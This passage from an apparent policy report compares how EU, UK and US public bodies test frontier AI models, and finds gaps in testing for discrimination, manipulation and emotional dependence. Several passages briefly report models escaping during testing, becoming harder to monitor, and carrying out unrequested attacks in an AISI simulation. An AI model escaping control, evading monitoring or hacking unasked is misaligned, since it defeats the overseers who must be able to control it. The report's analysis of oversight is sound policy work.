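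The EU's list of harms is also longer. Makers of the most advanced models must address the risks of cyber attacks, models escaping human control, and nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological incidents. They must also address harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, names all of these as specific systemic risks except threats to fundamental rights. Harmful manipulation is therefore an official priority for the EU but is not on the UK or US lists. Discrimination and privacy fall under fundamental rights, but with less specific instructions.

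The duty to address these risks falls on the companies. In an open letter to EU leaders, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell object that the most demanding obligations rest on the companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Martino Lena objects that companies decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that the law does not make them disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Without one, two companies could both report that they had checked for manipulation when one had run a month-long study with volunteers and the other had asked its chatbot fifty questions.

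The Commission has started paying for tests of its own. It planned a €9.08 million tender in six parts, five of which each cover one type of risk: weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and "sociotechnical risks". The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes the work as modelling the risks and developing evaluations. The summary doesn't define sociotechnical risks, which might include discrimination, so the table lists the EU's work on discrimination as unclear.

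FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, leads the group that won the weapons contract. Its plans include testing how far AI could help people who want to build such weapons, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. It will also attack models as a subcontractor on the manipulation contract. The EU is the only one of the three governments known to have bought a manipulation test as part of enforcing a law. Another member of the weapons group, SecureBio (2026), had already won a contract for biological evaluations from CAISI. The European and American biology tests may therefore be similar, which would make their results easier to compare, but they would also share blind spots. Both organisations' announcements cover planned work and include no results for any model.

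### What the AI Office has done so far

The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some of the requests concerned safety, security and independent evaluations of models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can then evaluate a model itself.

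By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recently had, where these had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* that it is uncertain whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while a company is still testing it. If the Act doesn't cover such a model, the AI Office's powers would be weakest for the kind of loss of control that AISI found in July.

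The Office has not announced an evaluation under Article 92. On 27 November it was still collecting ideas for a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which outside experts work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. In its *Call for participants* (2026), the European Commission asks who should qualify, how evaluators could widen the scope partway through, and on what grounds a company could delay or black out their findings. Any terms on these matters in the British and American testing agreements are private. An evaluator with the right to widen the scope could start by testing cyber-attack risks, notice that the model was deceiving its users, and investigate that without negotiating again.

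ENISA has gone further than the AI Office, but only on cyber attacks and only after release. In May 2026 European officials still had no hands-on access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, although AISI had tested it. By then the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*).

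Anthropic had agreed in principle in June, before the AI Office could enforce anything. Thirty members of the European Parliament had also pressed for access, and the Commission did not tell Clubic whether political pressure was decisive. The case is therefore weak evidence that legal powers help. It is better evidence that a voluntary relationship can work faster than a legal one, because AISI saw Anthropic's model months before any European body did.

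Other EU rules apply to some of these harms without any public test. Chatbots must be identified as automated, and deepfakes must be labelled. From 2 December 2026, the EU bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. From December 2027, certain organisations that use high-risk AI will have to assess how their own use of it affects fundamental rights. On emotional dependence, Uuk reports that the AI Act's Advisory Forum discussed AI companions in November as a possible topic for its future work.

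### GPT-6 Astra, domain by domain

GPT-6 Astra is a good example because OpenAI sells ChatGPT in all three places, and public bodies in two of them are known to have tested the model.

Loss of control is the clearest case, because AISI's simulation of unrequested attacks used a pre-release version of Astra. AISI published the result only after Astra's release, so some of the work may have continued after that.

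Public testing covers cyber attack only in part. The same simulation required the model to hack, so it gave AISI some information about Astra's skill. But AISI was counting attacks that nobody had requested, not measuring how far a model gets when a criminal asks for its help. ENISA's test came after the release. The NSA may have reviewed the model under the secret American framework, but outsiders cannot check.

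The American centre had an agreement with OpenAI that covered access to major models before release, so it quite likely tested for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons risks. The government has not published such a test, and the European contractors have not reported results for any model. AISI could also have used its method for measuring how much a model helps with fraud.

Discrimination is different because it is hard to name a body that would have run the test. AISI had instructions to focus on other things. The British regulators can't examine a model before release, and ARIA's pilot finished long before Astra existed. The GSA's clause was a draft and would apply only if an agency wanted to buy the model. In the EU, OpenAI itself had to address threats to fundamental rights, and the AI Office could have asked how it did so.

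Manipulation, privacy and election misinformation look slightly better, since AISI has experiments it could adapt. A fixed set of election questions would take a few days to run on a new model, but AISI has not announced running one on Astra. No public body in the three places has published a method for testing emotional dependence.

Before Astra's release, public bodies had therefore openly tested one of the eleven domains, or two if the hacking simulation also counts as a cyber test. A generous estimate would assume that officials secretly tested every other domain in the British or American remit. That would add four domains (biological weapons, chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and fraud) and bring the total to six. Even then, no public body would have tested manipulation, discrimination, emotional dependence, privacy or election misinformation.

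Counting domains gives them all equal weight, but a government could reasonably care more about a thorough cyber test than about five quick tests in other domains. The total also depends on the company. Anthropic reportedly gave AISI no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, so the British part of the count would start at zero for that model, even for cyber attacks.

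## Whether the security focus causes the gaps

Even on a generous count, no public body tested GPT-6 Astra for manipulation, discrimination, emotional dependence, privacy or election misinformation before its release. Critics blame the ministers who told the institutes to concentrate on security. But testers might also have skipped these harms because they had too little money, because the harms are hard to measure until people are using a model, or because companies can refuse testing. Britain before February 2025 is a useful comparison because the institute's official job then included social harms.

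### The British plan for social harms

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) set out plans for four kinds of evaluation. One, "societal impacts", covered psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, damage to democracy and systemic discrimination. These include all five harms missing from the Astra count. Staff would run some of the evaluations before a model's release and others afterwards, using records of its use and reports of incidents.

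The institute had already done some work on bias for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that month, and it later described two studies (AI Safety Institute, 2024). In one, staff repeated an academic experiment on newer image generators. They used prompts such as "a poor white person" and took the first 12 pictures from each model. The newer models produced better pictures but kept the stereotypes, and in some cases that prompt still produced mostly non-white faces.

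In the second study, the institute's own staff tested whether a language model's career advice to teenagers would change with the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs. They invented profiles of teenagers and had the model recommend a career while acting as the teenager's friend. When a teenager interested in French and history had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it suggested diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%.

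This is close to the test that Birtwistle wanted, but nothing suggests that staff ran it on an unreleased model. The institute did not name the models. It said the summit demonstrations showed what the current generation could do and were not meant to present "robust evaluations research". The gap of 80 percentage points comes from one example, probably picked because it was striking, so the average gap across all the profiles may have been much smaller.

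In February 2024 the institute hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on social harms. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, called the institute's first major project "the sociotechnical evaluation of frontier AI systems", meaning an evaluation of people as well as software. This weakens his claim a year later that the focus had been on security from the start. Around the time it hired Summerfield, the institute advertised for people to lead its work on cyber misuse, loss of control and safeguards, but not social harms, probably because he was about to take that job.

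The AI Safety Institute's next published results left out social harms. In the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth announced its first technical blog post on model evaluations, which covered models already on the market. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* reports tests of five models' cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, and of their safeguards. By November the institute had evaluated 16 models and listed "the impacts on society" among its tests' targets, but it had not published results on social impacts for any named model. The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 that winter didn't cover social harms either.

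The plan for social tests that Kyle ended in February 2025 was fifteen months old, and there is no public evidence that staff had carried it out. They may have run social tests on some of the 16 models and withheld the results, since the institute said it could not publish everything.

### What the new remit changed

Job adverts are a better guide to the new remit's effect than ministers' statements. In summer 2024 the AI Safety Institute was recruiting researchers for a societal impacts team, and gave trust in information, psychological wellbeing, cognitive wellbeing and "unequal outcomes" as examples of what the team studied. The team was recruiting again in June 2026, and the examples in the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer* advert are criminal activity, trust in information, psychological wellbeing and malicious social engineering (tricking people into giving away money, information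 or access).

The later advert no longer listed unequal outcomes and had added crime. Both changes match Kyle's instructions, which makes the adverts the best evidence that the remit affected what staff work on. Both lists are only examples, so someone on the team may still be studying bias, but a team recruiting for that work would presumably mention it.

The team survived, which partly fits Kyle's promise, reported in The Independent, that the institute's work "won't change". In May 2025 techUK (2025), the technology industry's trade association, was still describing the institute's research on how AI might disrupt society or manipulate opinion.

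Psychological wellbeing is on both lists, but the institute has not published a pre-release test for it under either remit, so the renaming can't explain that gap. It also can't easily explain why the criminal misuse team, which ministers asked for by name, has published methods but no result for an unreleased model. CAISI did examine Chinese models for censorship after the White House told it to, so government instructions do sometimes lead to tests.

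In the US, the emphasis on security predates Lutnick's statement. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) describes the institute's guidelines from that summer, which covered how developers could prevent the misuse of their models against "individuals, public safety, and national security". A hiring tool that marks down applicants for their surname involves no misuse, so it would have fallen outside those guidelines a year before the American institute dropped "safety" from its name.

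The remit therefore explains the British gap on discrimination better than it explains the other gaps. Even there, something else had kept the institute from carrying out the plan for fifteen months. In February 2024 the institute wrote that its next social evaluations would focus on psychological effects and on what people come to believe, so its interest may already have been shifting.

### Money and staff

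In early 2024, the obvious explanation for the gaps was a shortage of staff. The institute had 23 technical researchers in February and just over 30 in May, and it said it could not evaluate every released model. It chose subjects in which it already had the skills or could find a partner that had them. A new institute in that position might reasonably leave social harms until its second year.

That explanation gets weaker as the institute grows. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* describes an AISI team's studies of how AI influences people, with nearly 100,000 participants. In some of the studies, which followed the same people over time, participants sought more companionship from AI while enjoying it less. AISI has therefore moved past planning its work on emotional dependence, although its list of posts shows little of that work. AISI can fund research on this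 scale, so it can also afford a few thousand questions about careers.

The career study needed no volunteers. Staff wrote the profiles, gave them to the model and counted the answers. Repeating the study on another model would take mostly computing time, because the profiles already exist. Lack of money is therefore a poor explanation for why the UK institute does not test for discrimination, though it better explains the absence of month-long studies of lonely users. In the US, where the institute has about $10 million a year for all its work, lack of money could explain both gaps.

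But a test also takes staff time. If a company hands over a model two weeks before launch, the people who would run the career questions may be busy finishing the cyber tests. AISI does not publish how its staff divide their time in those weeks.

### Harms that appear only in use

In May 2024, Hogarth offered another explanation, writing that many of the risks from AI "won't be inherent to the model" and will come from how people deploy it. He used the point to introduce a research programme on society's resilience, which suggests that AISI was already studying social harms separately from its tests of models.

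Gausen's findings support him on emotional dependence. Users became most attached to a chatbot that sought a relationship with them moderately, rather than strongly or hardly at all. A chatbot's warmth depends partly on the company's instructions, so testing the model alone would not distinguish a mildly habit-forming product from a strongly habit-forming one.

Before release, testers could still set the model to three levels of warmth, give each version to a separate group, and report the full range of results to the developer. This would be slow, and the developer might launch a product with a fourth setting. But it would at least show whether the model can be made habit-forming, roughly as a cyber test shows whether a model can be made to hack.

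Security tests depend on context too. AISI's cyber ranges, for example, have no active defenders. AI agents raise a similar problem, because the final result may not show what the agent did to reach it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that someone checking whether an agent had booked the right flight might miss a huge mistake it made along the way. He said there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents behave in the real world. Governments test agents anyway because they are worried about them. Difficulty is therefore a better reason for a poor or late test of emotional dependence than for having no test.

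The argument is even weaker for discrimination. A small team of staff built the career study in 2023 around a chatbot acting as a friend, because they wanted a realistic setting. The study found a large difference in a model's advice without using any employer's software, though some bias will depend on a particular employer's software, as Narayan's defenders could point out.

### Whether companies stood in the way

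Companies can refuse testing, so they might be the reason for the gaps. In February 2024, however, the UK institute reported that the leading developers had agreed to work with governments on testing for harmful capabilities, in "domains such as national security and societal impacts". On paper, then, they had accepted work on societal impacts. Microsoft did so again in May 2026, when it agreed to joint research on what the UK AI Security Institute calls "societal resilience".

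The April 2024 tests are stronger evidence. All five models were already in public use, so AISI needed nobody's permission and faced no launch date. Its remit then included social harms, but its results covered none of them. Neither the companies' freedom to decline nor Kyle's instructions, which came ten months later, can explain this omission. The most likely reasons are that Summerfield had only just arrived and that other tests were ready first.

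Open-weight models provide more recent evidence, because the institutes can test them without a company's consent. If fear of refusal were the main obstacle, the institutes would be testing these models for discrimination, even if they kept to hacking with closed ones. The published reports on Chinese open-weight models instead cover hacking, biology, safeguards and, in one case, censorship.

Companies still have a small influence on the institutes, because a director who wants to see the next model has some reason not to annoy its developer. Such caution would not be visible to the public. A former tester could describe it, but none has so far.

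### Whether the institutes' list spreads

If other evaluators copy the institutes' priorities, the gaps will be wider than the institutes' own work suggests. The clearest place to look is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. The accord has four layers, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, both describe:

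1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, during training and deployment, "around areas like cyber security, biosecurity, and chemical threats". It also makes sure that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
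4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The executives came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. RedState also counts Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as signatories, but Hindustan Times reports that they attended without signing. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. It does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could later become law.

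The accord lists the same three subjects, in the same order, as the Commerce Department's June 2025 instructions to CAISI. The same administration wrote both, so the match doesn't show that CAISI's staff supplied the list. The accord also adds alignment and unintended hacking, no doubt because of the summer's incidents. The word "like" in the accord allows a company to add other subjects. But an auditor who did only what the accord calls for could approve a developer whose chatbot gives teenagers different career advice depending on their parents' jobs.

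AI companies and US officials were already pairing biology with hacking before either institute existed. In 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, promised the White House security testing, partly by independent experts, for risks such as those to biosecurity and cybersecurity. The journalists O'Brien and Miller noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology. The institutes probably inherited their list from companies and officials who already had these concerns.

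Private evaluators also shaped the institutes' early work. At Bletchley, AISI's demonstrations of autonomous AI came largely from the private research groups METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, and the security firm Trail of Bits worked on the cyber study. The institute began by looking for partners with skills it lacked, and the people who had them mostly studied weapons, hacking and loss of control.

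Influence in the other direction is plausible but harder to show. AISI publicly released its testing software, Inspect, and by November 2024 other governments and some leading developers were using it. The institute was then adding dozens of ready-made evaluations. A developer with little time will probably run the tests that come with the software. SecureBio's contracts with both CAISI and the EU could also spread methods.

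The EU and the American states seem to have drawn up their lists of risks without the institutes. The EU included manipulation in its list. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that the EU's Code of Practice requires developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access. The AI Act also provides for conformity assessments, before release to the market, of systems that help decide on loans, benefits or medical care, where discrimination is an obvious danger. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are aimed at catastrophic harm, and legislators with that aim will include weapons and hacking without needing to consult a government tester. If a drafting record cited AISI or CAISI as the reason for choosing these subjects, that would be evidence that the legislators copied the institutes.

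### Company-hired evaluators and the clearinghouse

Logan Koepke of Upturn told the Associated Press in November 2026 that the growth of private evaluation leaves "this unclear mission for government evaluators". Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have been promoting independent evaluators, though their companies can limit those evaluators' access or stop using them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* also cites support for independent verification from Google DeepMind and in a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress.

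One answer to Koepke, from the British founding plan, is that only governments can test for national security threats because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. If governments kept those tests and left the rest to private firms, the institutes would have a clear role, but testing for discrimination and manipulation would fall to evaluators whom AI companies choose and pay. Those evaluators would have little reason to look for problems their clients hadn't asked about.

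*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a different approach. Congress would create a federal body to oversee private auditors without doing the audits itself. The body would accredit firms against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that opt in, and decide which auditor examines which company, so a developer could no longer pick a lenient auditor or threaten to drop a strict one. Tech Policy Press' earlier *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* has a similar aim but puts an independent nonprofit in charge of the money.

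Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer this arrangement to direct government testing partly because they believe two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But their clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so a White House that wanted to influence CAISSI could try to influence the clearinghouse too. The fee is also optional, so a company that disliked the arrangement could stay out.

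The clearinghouse would settle who pays auditors and who chooses them. Whether it narrowed the gaps would depend on its minimum standards, since auditors will mostly check what the standards require. If officials took the subjects from the accord, accredited auditors across the country would examine hacking and biology, and the institutes' priorities would spread further than they have now. If the standards included a test like the career study, a company that opted in could expect an auditor to run it, even if the test fell outside CAISSI's remit.

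### Comparisons that would show cause

Comparing AISI before and after February 2025 can't show on its own whether the security focus causes the gaps, because too much else changed at the same time. The institute grew, models became much better at acting on their own, and the companies' relations with governments shifted. A better comparison would keep most of those things the same and vary the remit.

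Other countries' institutes offer the closest comparison. By November 2024, AISI was one of ten members of an international network of these institutes. If another member with social harms in its remit, reasonable funding and early access to models had run pre-release tests for discrimination, that would be good evidence that Kyle's decision caused the gap. If none had, the cause would more likely be something the institutes share, such as the difficulty of the tests or the habits of the people they hire. The comparison is limited because few institutes get access to unreleased models as often as AISI does.

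Ministers could run a cleaner comparison by telling AISI that it may test for bias again, giving it no extra money, and waiting for the next important open-weight model. Staff already have a method, and they could test the model for as long as they needed without any company's consent. If they published a result within a few months, the remit had probably held them back. If they didn't, the cause would have to be their own priorities or a shortage of time.

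That experiment would provide little evidence about emotional dependence, which takes weeks to measure and depends on the finished product. The EU's manipulation contract is a better guide to such harms. The contractors have money and a legal mandate, and the AI Office can demand access to models. If they can't produce a manipulation test that is usable before a model's release, adding the subject to AISI's remit probably wouldn't produce one either.
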